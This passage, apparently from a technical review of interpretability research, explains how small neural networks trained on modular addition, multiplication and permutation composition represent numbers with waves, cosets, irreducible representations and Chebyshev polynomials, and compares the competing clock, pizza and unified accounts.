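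Zhong and colleagues next trained many transformers with a mixture of constant and standard attention. As the share of standard attention rose, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks switched at a higher share of standard attention, which they attribute to the greater capacity of wide linear layers. Networks near the boundary may use the pizza algorithm on some circles and the clock algorithm on others.

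These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Other embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, for which Zhong and colleagues give only preliminary findings. The low percentages don't show that most networks work without waves, because the test for circularity requires each of the four main directions of variation to be almost a pure wave. A network with two equally strong circles might fail because those directions mix the two.

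### A solution written by hand

A few months earlier, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had written down weights that solve the task without any training. The network is an MLP with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron receives

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

squares it, and passes the result to candidate c with weight cos(wc + φ₃). The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

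Multiplying this out gives a sum of many waves. In one of them, cos(w(a + b − c)), the phases cancel, so its contributions from different neurons add up. Every other wave keeps some random phase, so these waves nearly cancel when summed over many neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) contains a similar derivation. Extra neurons here only add copies of the same frequencies with different phases, which improves the cancellation. The weights also work with ReLU, although reaching perfect accuracy then requires more neurons.

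Gromov also trained such networks and found periodic weights, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ concentrated around zero. The trained phases were not fully random and cancelled the unwanted waves better than random phases did. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues object in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) that weights with roughly one frequency per neuron do not show that a trained network follows the formula.

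It is not obvious whether Gromov's network is a clock or a pizza. The identity for sums of cosines turns a neuron's input into

2 cos((w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos((w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2).

If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the first factor is the same throughout the group, so all its neurons output zero on the same pairs of inputs, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently across neurons, the neurons output zero at different values of a − b, and the average over many neurons no longer depends on a − b. The same neuron formula then gives logits of the clock's form, even though the network does not multiply the inputs before they reach the neurons.

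### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons double the angle in transformers with constant attention, where the input phases φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. In their main network, with modulus 59 and 512 neurons, most neurons have one dominant frequency. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, as Gromov's rule requires when φ₁ = φ₂. Among neurons with the same dominant frequency, the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

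A sum over evenly spread phases approximates an integral. Leaving out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for all neurons of a frequency, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π.

We can check this by calling the angle inside the ReLU θ. The output wave becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), and the ReLU is nonzero only for θ between −π/2 and π/2. On that range, the sine part of the output wave integrates to zero by symmetry. The cosine part gives cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ, which is 2 − 4/3 = ⅔.

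Each neuron contributes one rectangle under this curve. Its phase fixes where the rectangle samples the curve, and the size of its weights fixes the width. For the four key frequencies of the main network, the sum of the rectangles differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. (Yip and colleagues also derived guaranteed error bounds, which are much looser.)

They repeated the analysis on networks trained from 151 random starting points. In 100 of these networks, each neuron's input and output weights shared a dominant frequency. Of those 100, 78 closely followed the phase-doubling rule at all key frequencies, but only 54 had phases that passed a rough test for even spacing. Across the individual frequencies checked in these 100 networks, the integration errors were still below 10% in 82% of cases. Numerical integration therefore describes many of these networks well, but not all.

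A network can add its inputs like a pizza and still produce the logits of a clock, which complicates the classification. The main network should be a pizza by design, but the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the absolute-value part of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The difference comes from weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which compensate for the pizza's loss of signal near half a turn. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, which removes such waves and may partly explain why the pizza formula fitted so well in their analysis.

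### How evenly spread phases cancel noise

The 512-neuron network at modulus 23 in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* is organized the same way. Each neuron has one frequency and an output phase twice its input phase, and the neurons have similar strengths.

The unwanted waves in this network carry phases of 2φ and 4φ, so they cancel only if the doubled and quadrupled phases balance. Two neurons with phases of 0 and 180 degrees balance at first, but doubling makes both phases equivalent to 0. Three neurons at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are enough if the activation is x², because doubling or quadrupling these angles only reorders them. The researchers multiplied the phases in a frequency group of the trained network by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and averaged the cosines and sines each time. All the averages were close to zero.

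They compare the result to a majority vote. Each neuron's output favours some wrong answers, but these errors differ from neuron to neuron, while all the neurons share the signal for a + b. In their comparisons with a fixed number of neurons, covering all frequencies and phases evenly gave the largest margin between the right answer and the wrong ones.

Phase symmetry cannot remove the false peaks at 2a and 2b, because they come from a factor shared by all the neurons. Removing them requires independent phases for the two inputs, as in Gromov's construction. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study networks with separate weights for each input. They prove that, in an idealized form of training with squaring neurons, the output phase becomes the sum of the two input phases. Their proof covers modular addition and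 every other finite commutative group (a finite set with a reversible operation in which order does not matter).

### Approximate cosets and the Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues propose that clocks, pizzas and MLPs are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, the remainders modulo those factors determine any number below the modulus. For example, take 91 = 7 × 13 and a sum that leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets among the numbers below 91. Each set of numbers that share a remainder is called a coset.

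With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 has period 6, so it takes the same value at all numbers in a coset, meaning those that leave the same remainder modulo 6. With modulus 67, which is prime, no such sets exist. But a wave of frequency 11 has period 6.09, so its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are still nearly equal (1, 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96). McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers that sit next to each other in the wave's cycle an approximate coset. They prove that a first-layer neuron that adds a wave in a and a wave in b is active on an approximate coset containing the correct answer.

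In their account, each frequency narrows down the possible answers differently, and the output layer picks the candidate that fits all of them. The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is consistent with this account, because the number of prime factors of a modulus n also grows no faster than log n.

McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. At modulus 66, all the architectures they tested did prefer frequencies that give exact cosets. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that give no exact coset, and neurons with either kind of frequency behaved much the same.

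The theorem is a loose analogy, however. In both examples above, the wave is positive at half of the numbers, so one approximate coset rules out very little, and most of the precision comes from adding several waves. With a prime modulus, there are no smaller remainders to combine. The abstract algorithm requires only a modest number of frequencies and suitable phases, so almost any network that adds with a few Fourier modes would qualify. The claim about log n is more informative because it is a numerical prediction, and it held for both kinds of transformer and for MLPs.

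Part of the apparent conflict with Nanda and colleagues also arises because the two papers measured different quantities. Nanda and colleagues fitted polynomials with products of waves to the neurons' activations, while McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of waves to the neurons' inputs before ReLU. Both descriptions can be right because ReLU itself creates products.

### Comparing the shapes of many circuits

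Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared clocks and pizzas by shape. They took all first-layer neurons of one frequency and plotted the inputs to these neurons as one point for each pair (a, b).

The phases determine the shape of this cloud of points. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the inputs to the neurons are combinations of two quantities, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β, and the points fill a flat disc. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs are combinations of four quantities, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If a network's attention had already computed cos(α + β) and sin(α + β), the points would lie on a circle, because all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point.

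Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs at modulus 59: the transformer with constant attention, the transformer with standard attention, an MLP that received the sum of the two embeddings, and an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. In both transformers and the MLP with summed embeddings, these pairs lay mostly near a = b, a sign that φ₁ and φ₂ are nearly equal. In the other MLP, the pairs were widely spread.

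The two transformer designs are very similar but not the same. They were 0.03 apart on a statistical measure that is zero for identical distributions, a small but statistically significant difference. Each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the second MLP.

They also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They examined one frequency group in each, and in both cases two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. This is the most direct evidence against a sharp division between clocks and pizzas, because the network that had served as the example of a clock looked like a pizza in its first layer.

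Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues followed the shapes through deeper networks by counting their holes with methods from topology. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. Across 100 runs of each model, the first layer was usually a disc in the transformers and the first MLP, and a torus in the second MLP. Later layers and logits tended towards a circle in all four designs, although the software sometimes reported a disc, at least partly because it misses small holes. The disc is a flattened torus, so they regard all four designs as computing the same map, from a torus of input pairs to a circle of answers.

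In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude from this work that the clock and the pizza are not distinct algorithms. They find pizza-like sums in the first layer of both transformers and clock-like products in later layers and logits. They present this as support for the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data arrive at similar solutions. The clock and the pizza had seemed to be a counterexample.

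### What is left of the distinction

The evidence counts against a pure clock, in which attention finishes the multiplication before the neurons begin. In the network Nanda and colleagues described, however, neurons do most of the multiplying at three of the five key frequencies. Later papers adopted the pure clock as a stricter version of that account, and refuting the pure clock leaves most of the original analysis intact.

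Some differences between the two transformers also remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both of Zhong's measures on their own networks. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two designs fairly well, with a statistical distance of 0.78, although neither measure classified every network correctly. They also found that some first-layer neurons in the standard transformer receive a wave in a + b in addition to the usual sum, so attention performs some of the multiplication. The single-circle experiment is also hard to reconcile with complete equivalence, because when one circle was left, only the constant-attention network failed at particular values of a − b.

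These findings are compatible with the discs. A gradient measures the response to slightly altered embeddings, including ones that belong to no number, while the discs describe only the 3,481 real input pairs. Two networks can agree closely on those pairs and still respond differently when the embeddings change. The two transformers' algorithms therefore probably differ in degree. Most first-layer neurons in both transformers add waves, and standard attention contributes a variable amount of multiplication.

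Whether that makes one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they argue that this makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. They tested a similarity measure on transformers they had programmed to recognize whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the list in different ways, and two looked for duplicates by counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The four sorting programs are one algorithm at a coarse level and four at a finer one. Sun and Toneva did not test modular addition, but clocks and pizzas seem to be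 related much as two sorting programs are.

Researchers still use both descriptions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), on modular multiplication, cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that one task can have several solutions, and then cites the account that unifies them. The unified account is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs at a larger modulus, but not to predict which sums a network will get wrong after losing all but one of its circles. That prediction still requires distinguishing between adding and multiplying.

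## Finding the right transform for multiplication and other operations

The Fourier modes described so far are waves over the numbers in their usual order. That order suits addition, because adding a fixed number shifts the phase of each wave by a fixed amount. Multiplying by a fixed number does not, and networks that had learned multiplication at first looked much messier than those that had learned addition. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and applied the ordinary Fourier transform to each. They found a few key frequencies for addition, but for multiplication they found all frequencies about equally, with stronger cosines than sines.

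They also found a hint that addition and multiplication networks differ mainly in their embeddings. They froze either the embedding or the inner layers of a trained network, then trained the rest on another operation. Embeddings from addition hindered learning multiplication, and embeddings from multiplication hindered learning addition. But when training data were scarce, inner layers from either operation sped up learning of the other. The test is not fully reliable, because frozen inner layers from a subtraction network made even subtraction harder to learn. Still, the results are what we would expect if the two networks run a similar algorithm on differently arranged numbers.

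### Multiplication as addition of exponents

For a prime modulus, there is an arrangement of the numbers that turns multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, it comes from the powers of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The powers of 3 modulo 7 include every number from 1 to 6, which makes 3 a generator. The exponent of 3 that produces a number is that number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers corresponds to adding their exponents modulo 6, because the powers repeat after six steps. For 2 × 4, the exponents are 2 and 4, which add up to 6, or 0 modulo 6. The number with exponent 0 is 1, which is also the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Zero is not a power of 3, so it needs separate treatment.

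A network that places numbers on circles in the order of their exponents can therefore multiply with the same mechanism that other networks use to add. This structure is hard to see in the ordinary Fourier transform. For example, a wave that alternates between +1 and −1 along the exponents has a single frequency, 3. In the usual order of the numbers 1 to 6, its values are +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1. If we set the value at 0 to zero and apply the ordinary transform, the power is exactly 7 at each of the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, so the spectrum is flat across the nonzero frequencies.

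For any prime modulus, not only 7, a cosine and sine of the same frequency over the exponents together have equal power at every ordinary frequency except 0. This follows from a classical result on Gauss sums. A very orderly multiplication network should therefore have a flat ordinary spectrum. The extra cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw may come partly from the number 0, which they included. If 0 has an unusual embedding, it creates a single spike that adds equally to the cosines of all frequencies and adds nothing to the sines.

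### A transformer that multiplies modulo 113

*The Discrete-Log Clock* tests this idea on a transformer with the same design and training settings as the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed. The network learns multiplication modulo 113, excluding 0, from 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs. It memorized these by about epoch 500 and began to answer unseen pairs correctly between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The generator is again 3, and the exponents run from 0 to 111. The analysis applies the same Fourier transform twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once with them ordered by exponent.

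| | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's power at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. The spectrum over the 56 available frequencies is nearly flat when the inputs are in their usual order, but has four peaks, at 2, 8, 47 and 56, when they are ordered by exponent. Results were similar for ten prime moduli from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. At modulus 113, about 80% of random starting points led to this structure.

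The operation itself determines the transform, so there was little room to keep trying reorderings until one made the spectrum look sparse. Modulus 113 has 48 generators, but they all produce the same peaks under different frequency labels.

If α, β and γ are the exponents of a, b and a candidate answer c, the proposed score for c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(α + β − γ)/112) over the four key frequencies. This is the clock's formula with exponents in place of numbers. The exponents of c and 113 − c always differ by 56, which is half a cycle, and a wave of even frequency has the same value at both. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 therefore give c and 113 − c identical scores, and only frequency 47 can separate them. If this formula is right, removing frequency 47 should make the network confuse each answer with its negative, but the paper reports no such ablation. The paper's evidence that periodic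 structure is present is very strong. The stripes in the neurons' activations, which follow α + β, suggest that the network computes with this structure, but the causal evidence is weaker than for addition.

Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) had already used this reordering in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*. They constructed weights for an MLP that multiplies using discrete logarithms. They also trained such a network, with a modulus of 97 and 500 neurons, and found that its neurons were periodic once the weights were sorted by exponent. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes the dense spectra in both earlier papers to the ordinary transform. That explains the transformers of Furuta and colleagues well, but the MLP's neurons cover all frequencies even when the weights are sorted by exponent. McCracken and colleagues found the same in MLPs with one hidden layer that learn addition, so this density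 probably comes from the architecture.

### Which operations reduce to addition

Doshi and colleagues propose that standard networks can learn an operation on a and b modulo a prime if it has the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)),

where g₁, g₂ and h each relabel or transform a single number. For multiplication, g₁ and g₂ are discrete logarithms and h turns an exponent back into a number. For a² + b², g₁ and g₂ are squares and h does nothing. A less obvious case is ab + a + b, which Furuta and colleagues' transformers also learned. It equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so it is multiplication after a shift of both inputs, and the suitable order is that of the exponents of a + 1 and b + 1.

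The proposal is unproven, but experiments support it. Doshi and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen pairs differed clearly between polynomials that have this form and polynomials that don't. Furuta and colleagues saw no clear Fourier pattern in networks that failed to learn their task, and most of the failures they saw were with polynomials that cannot be factorised. These failures seem to come from training, since Doshi and colleagues could build a working network for any polynomial by hand, using a separate multiplier for each term and then an adder.

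### Numbers without an inverse

Discrete logarithms work for a prime modulus p because the numbers from 1 to p − 1 form a group under multiplication modulo p. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. How the elements are bracketed must not matter, one element (the identity) must leave every element unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 and 4 are inverses because their product is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

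With a composite modulus, some numbers have no inverse. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so multiplication by 3 loses information that no later multiplication can restore. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied how a one-layer transformer handles this, mainly with the modulus 165 = 3 × 5 × 11.

Numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus form a layer. Modulo 15, the layer with greatest common divisor 3 contains 3, 6, 9 and 12. These four numbers form a group under multiplication with 6 as the identity, because 6 × 3 = 18, which reduces to 3, 6 × 12 = 72, which reduces to 12, and so on. The inverse of 12 in this group is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36, which reduces to 6. To check whether 12 is the right answer to 4 × 3, the network could multiply 4 × 3 by this inverse and see whether the result is 6. It is, because 4 × 3 × 3 = 36.

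Modulo 165, the numbers fall into eight layers, each containing between 1 and 80 numbers. Chen and colleagues propose that the network first works out which layer contains the answer, then compares candidates within that layer using waves suited to it. A few frequencies do dominate the embedding in the large layers. In the layer of 80 numbers, 8 of 79 frequencies account for 97% of the variance. This measure is less informative in smaller layers, since reaching 99% in the layer of 8 numbers takes 4 of its 7 frequencies. One attention head's weights change mostly from layer to layer, while the other three heads' weights also vary within layers.

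The predicted scores explain 71% of the variance in the logits for the largest layer, the worst fit, and 99% for a layer of two numbers, the best fit. For comparison, cosines explained 95% in the modulus-113 addition network.

Chen and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational. The layers also share frequencies, so the network may instead multiply modulo 3, 5 and 11 separately, which would produce the same layers without any explicit sorting. Their account also requires a modulus not divisible by any square number above 1. Modulo 4, for example, the number 2 has a layer to itself, but that layer is not a group because 2 × 2 = 0 lies outside it.

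### Permutations and irreducible representations

The order of the inputs has not mattered so far, but it does for permutations. If three objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB. Angles cannot represent this because they add up to the same total in either order, but matrices can because their product can depend on the order.

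A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no smaller space, such as a line within a plane, is mapped into itself by all the matrices. The six permutations of three objects have three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every permutation.
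- The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.
- The standard representation places the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation becomes a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which is a 2 × 2 matrix.

Together these have 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 matrix entries. Any list of six numbers, one for each permutation, is a weighted sum of these six entries, just as any list of 113 numbers is a weighted sum of 113 Fourier modes. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and their entries are sines and cosines. In general, a Fourier transform for a group measures how much of each irreducible representation a function contains.

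### Multiplying matrices or checking positions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this theory to generalize the addition algorithm to all finite groups. In their account, a network looks up matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them in its neurons to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the highest score goes to c = ab. For modular addition it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock's score up to a factor of 2.

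Chughtai and colleagues' main example is an MLP with one hidden layer that composes pairs of the 120 permutations of five objects. Traces from two representations, the sign and the four-dimensional standard one, explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. When they replaced the logits with this approximation, the loss fell by 70%. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which matches the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus the sign. They also report extracting the matrices ρ(ab), which represent the product of the two inputs, from the neurons' activations.

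Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They began with histograms of the neurons' inputs before ReLU, where most neurons took only a handful of distinct values. Each value belonged to a coset, which here means a set such as all 24 permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5. (These cosets are exact, unlike the approximate ones in modular addition.)

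Their explanation needs no matrices. Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined permutation moves an object from place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves the object to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place m′ to place 5, so the object ends up in place 5 exactly when m = m′. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the value of m′ from the value of m, so its input is zero exactly when m = m′. This neuron and a second one with all signs reversed together give the absolute value of the difference. A nonzero result counts as evidence against this move. With five starting places and five destinations, 25 such checks are enough to identify any permutation.

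Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering 128 trained networks:

| Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also lowered the loss, which is expected if pairs of neurons were already approximating an absolute value. Removing the neurons that did not respond to cosets had no effect on accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks.

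They could not find matrix multiplication in the neurons, except in the sign representation, where it is just multiplication by ±1. They also do not accept the fit to the logits as evidence for it, because a network can produce the same scores without multiplying matrices. The trace of a permutation in the standard representation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The trace for abc⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1. A network can produce exactly these scores by checking positions one by one and adding up the agreements.

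Fitting a basis chosen in advance can mislead. A dense result may mean only that the basis does not suit the task, as happens for multiplication with the inputs in their usual numerical order. A sparse result is better evidence, but several computations can produce one. The irreducible representations are natural coordinates for any function that respects the group's structure, so they will fit the logits of many algorithms that solve the task.

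### An account that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both observations about individual neurons were right. The neurons contain a single irreducible representation, and they are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. Together they restrict a neuron's response to an input x to the form

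bᵀρ(x)a,

where a and b are vectors and b belongs to a small set that the matrices merely rearrange. For permutations of five objects, the standard representation has such a set of five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The matrices permute these vectors just as the permutations move the objects. This explains the cosets, because all permutations that take one vector to the same place give the neuron the same value.

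The complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. This explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest suitable set for the other representation has 10 vectors, so its complete circuit takes 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

Later work by He and colleagues supports part of this picture. They prove that, for any finite group, each neuron in idealized training with squaring neurons almost always ends up with one irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate). They also prove that the neuron's coefficient matrix has rank one, which gives the same form, bᵀρ(x)a. But the theorem does not confine b to a small set, so it predicts the representations but not the cosets.

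Networks can also implement matrix multiplication with fewer multiplications than the textbook method. That method takes eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, but Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough. In *Learning words in groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) studied networks whose hidden units multiply a weighted sum from one input by a weighted sum from the other. These networks often arrived at solutions with the smallest possible number of multiplications, in the dimensions where the researchers could check. Networks with standard activation functions behaved similarly, but the result is clearest in networks that have multiplication built in.

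Wu and colleagues tested how much their account explains by turning it into a proof of accuracy. For each trained network, a program builds an idealized version that follows the account exactly and calculates its margin between right and wrong answers. The program then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the bound, the real network's answer must be correct. The method saves time only if the account is good enough to replace checking every pair of inputs.

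Wu and colleagues applied the proof to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, and it took about a third as long as testing all the pairs. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks departed from the account behind the proof, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. This does not refute the coset account, as they acknowledge, since a cleverer proof might do better.

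Wu and colleagues also repeated the causal tests of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction as the original ones. Passing those tests is therefore only weak evidence for the account. Fits to individual neurons are also weak evidence, because all 100 networks had neurons that matched both the representations and the cosets, including the networks whose accuracy Wu and colleagues could not explain.

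## Where Chebyshev polynomials appear in networks

Chebyshev polynomials can describe many networks even more easily than irreducible representations can, because T_n(cos θ) = cos(nθ) turns any sum of cosines into a sum of polynomials. When they appear in an account of a neural network, a researcher may have rewritten cosines this way, the designer may have built the polynomials in, or the network may have learned them during training. The first two are common, but nobody has clearly shown that an ordinary network learned Chebyshev polynomials on a periodic task.

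### Harmonics created by a nonlinearity

When a neuron applies a nonlinear function to a wave, its output usually contains frequencies that its input did not. Squaring is the simplest case. Since T_2(x) = 2x² − 1,

x² = (1 + T_2(x))/2.

Setting x = cos θ in the Chebyshev polynomial T₂(x) = 2x² − 1 gives cos 2θ, so cos²θ is 1/2 plus half of cos 2θ. A neuron that squares a wave of frequency 5 therefore outputs a constant plus a wave of frequency 10.

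ReLU creates an endless series of harmonics:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ − (2/15π)cos 4θ + (2/35π)cos 6θ − …

The same coefficients give the Chebyshev series for ReLU(x) between −1 and 1. They shrink roughly as 1/n², with strengths of 0.21 for the second harmonic, 0.04 for the fourth and 0.02 for the sixth. There are no odd harmonics above the first, because ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2, which contributes only the first harmonic, and |x|/2, which is even and contributes only even harmonics.

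The factor ⅔ in the integral that Yip and colleagues used to describe ReLU neurons also comes from the series. This factor is π times the coefficient of cos 2θ. The output phase is twice the input phase, so the sum over evenly spread neurons keeps the second harmonic and cancels the others. If the output phase were three times the input phase, the sum would be zero.

All this follows from the shape of the activation function, whether or not the network represents T_2. One can use T_2 to rewrite the squares in the degree-2 polynomials that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their neurons without changing the polynomials' values.

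*Efficient Representation of multicategorical local Hilbert spaces* (2026) compares two versions of a network for describing quantum spins, one that receives powers of its inputs and one that receives Chebyshev polynomials of them. Both versions can represent exactly the same functions, but in some cases the Chebyshev version was more accurate and numerically better behaved during training. The choice of basis can therefore affect how well training works, even though the basis cannot be identified from the finished function.

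### How far stacked layers can reach

Several layers in a row create harmonics of harmonics, but only at certain frequencies. Yüce, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2021), in *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations*, worked out which ones for networks that store a signal, such as an image, as a function of coordinates. Suppose that a network receives waves of frequencies ω_1, …, ω_M, that its activation is a polynomial of degree K, and that it has L layers, the last of which only forms weighted sums. Every frequency in the output then has the form

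s_1ω_1 + s_2ω_2 + … + s_Mω_M,

where the s's are whole numbers, possibly negative, whose magnitudes add up to at most K^(L−1).

A network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons and input waves of frequencies 5 and 7 can produce the frequencies 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and 14. Each is a sum of integer multiples of 5 and 7, where the magnitudes of the integers add up to at most 2. A second hidden layer raises this limit to 4, so the highest reachable frequency becomes 28.

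Ke, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Aware Frequency Encoding for Implicit Neural Representations with Fourier-Chebyshev Features*, prove the same bound for networks whose inputs are Chebyshev polynomials, with degrees in place of frequencies. Their proof uses the product rule

T_p(x)T_q(x) = ½[T_{p+q}(x) + T_{|p−q|}(x)],

which is the formula for the product of two cosines in different notation. T_2 times T_3, for instance, is half of T_5 plus half of T_1.

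These theorems limit what a network can produce, but training may not find the weights needed to produce everything within that limit. In the image experiments of Ke and colleagues, extra layers barely improved a ReLU network with a fixed set of input waves. The bound also doesn't strictly apply to ReLU, because ReLU produces an infinite series of harmonics.

### A network limited by the degree of its activation

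*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (Kam, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) studies a network in which the degree of the activation determines exactly which tasks training can solve. The network represents the number a as ω^a, the point on the unit circle with coordinates cos(2πa/p) and sin(2πa/p), where ω = e^{2πi/p}. Each hidden neuron raises a weighted sum of ω^a and ω^b to the power k. The real part of (cos θ + i sin θ)^k is cos kθ, or T_k(cos θ), so this activation is a complex analogue of the Chebyshev polynomial.

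For a task f(a, b), the network has to output ω^{f(a,b)}. Multiplying out the power shows that its output can contain only k + 1 waves:

ω^{ka}, ω^{(k−1)a+b}, …, ω^{kb}.

With k = 2, these are waves in 2a, a + b and 2b, so the network can learn a + b but not a + 2b, which requires k = 3. In general, it can learn ma + nb, for small non-negative m and n, only if m + n = k. Adding neurons doesn't help, because they produce the same waves. Subtraction is impractical, because a − b modulo 97 equals a + 96b, which requires k = 97. Networks with real-valued waves avoid this problem because the product of two cosines contains both the sum and the difference of their frequencies.

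Kam and colleagues trained the network on 39 tasks modulo 97, with five different degrees and three runs each. The rule correctly predicted 584 of the 585 outcomes. The exception was a run on a + 5b with degree 6, and that task succeeded with longer training. In the runs that the rule predicted would fail, accuracy stayed at about 1% even on the training examples, so the network could not memorise them either. An ordinary ReLU network with one-hot inputs memorised all 39 tasks.

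The rule also depends on the waves the designer supplied as inputs. When Kam and colleagues trained the embeddings instead, the network learned 38 of the 39 tasks at every degree. Multiplication remained impossible because the network's outputs, arranged in a table with a row for each a and a column for each b, have rank at most k + 1, while the table of ω^{ab} has the full rank of 97. Transformers can still multiply, as the discrete-logarithm results show, because they score each possible answer separately and do not have to output ω^{ab}.

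### Which harmonics a network learns first

Chebyshev series also appear in the theory of training. Networks often learn slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated the size of this bias for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are points on a circle.

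They assumed a very wide network, whose weights change little during training. A fixed similarity function then determines how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. For two points separated by an angle θ between 0 and π, it is
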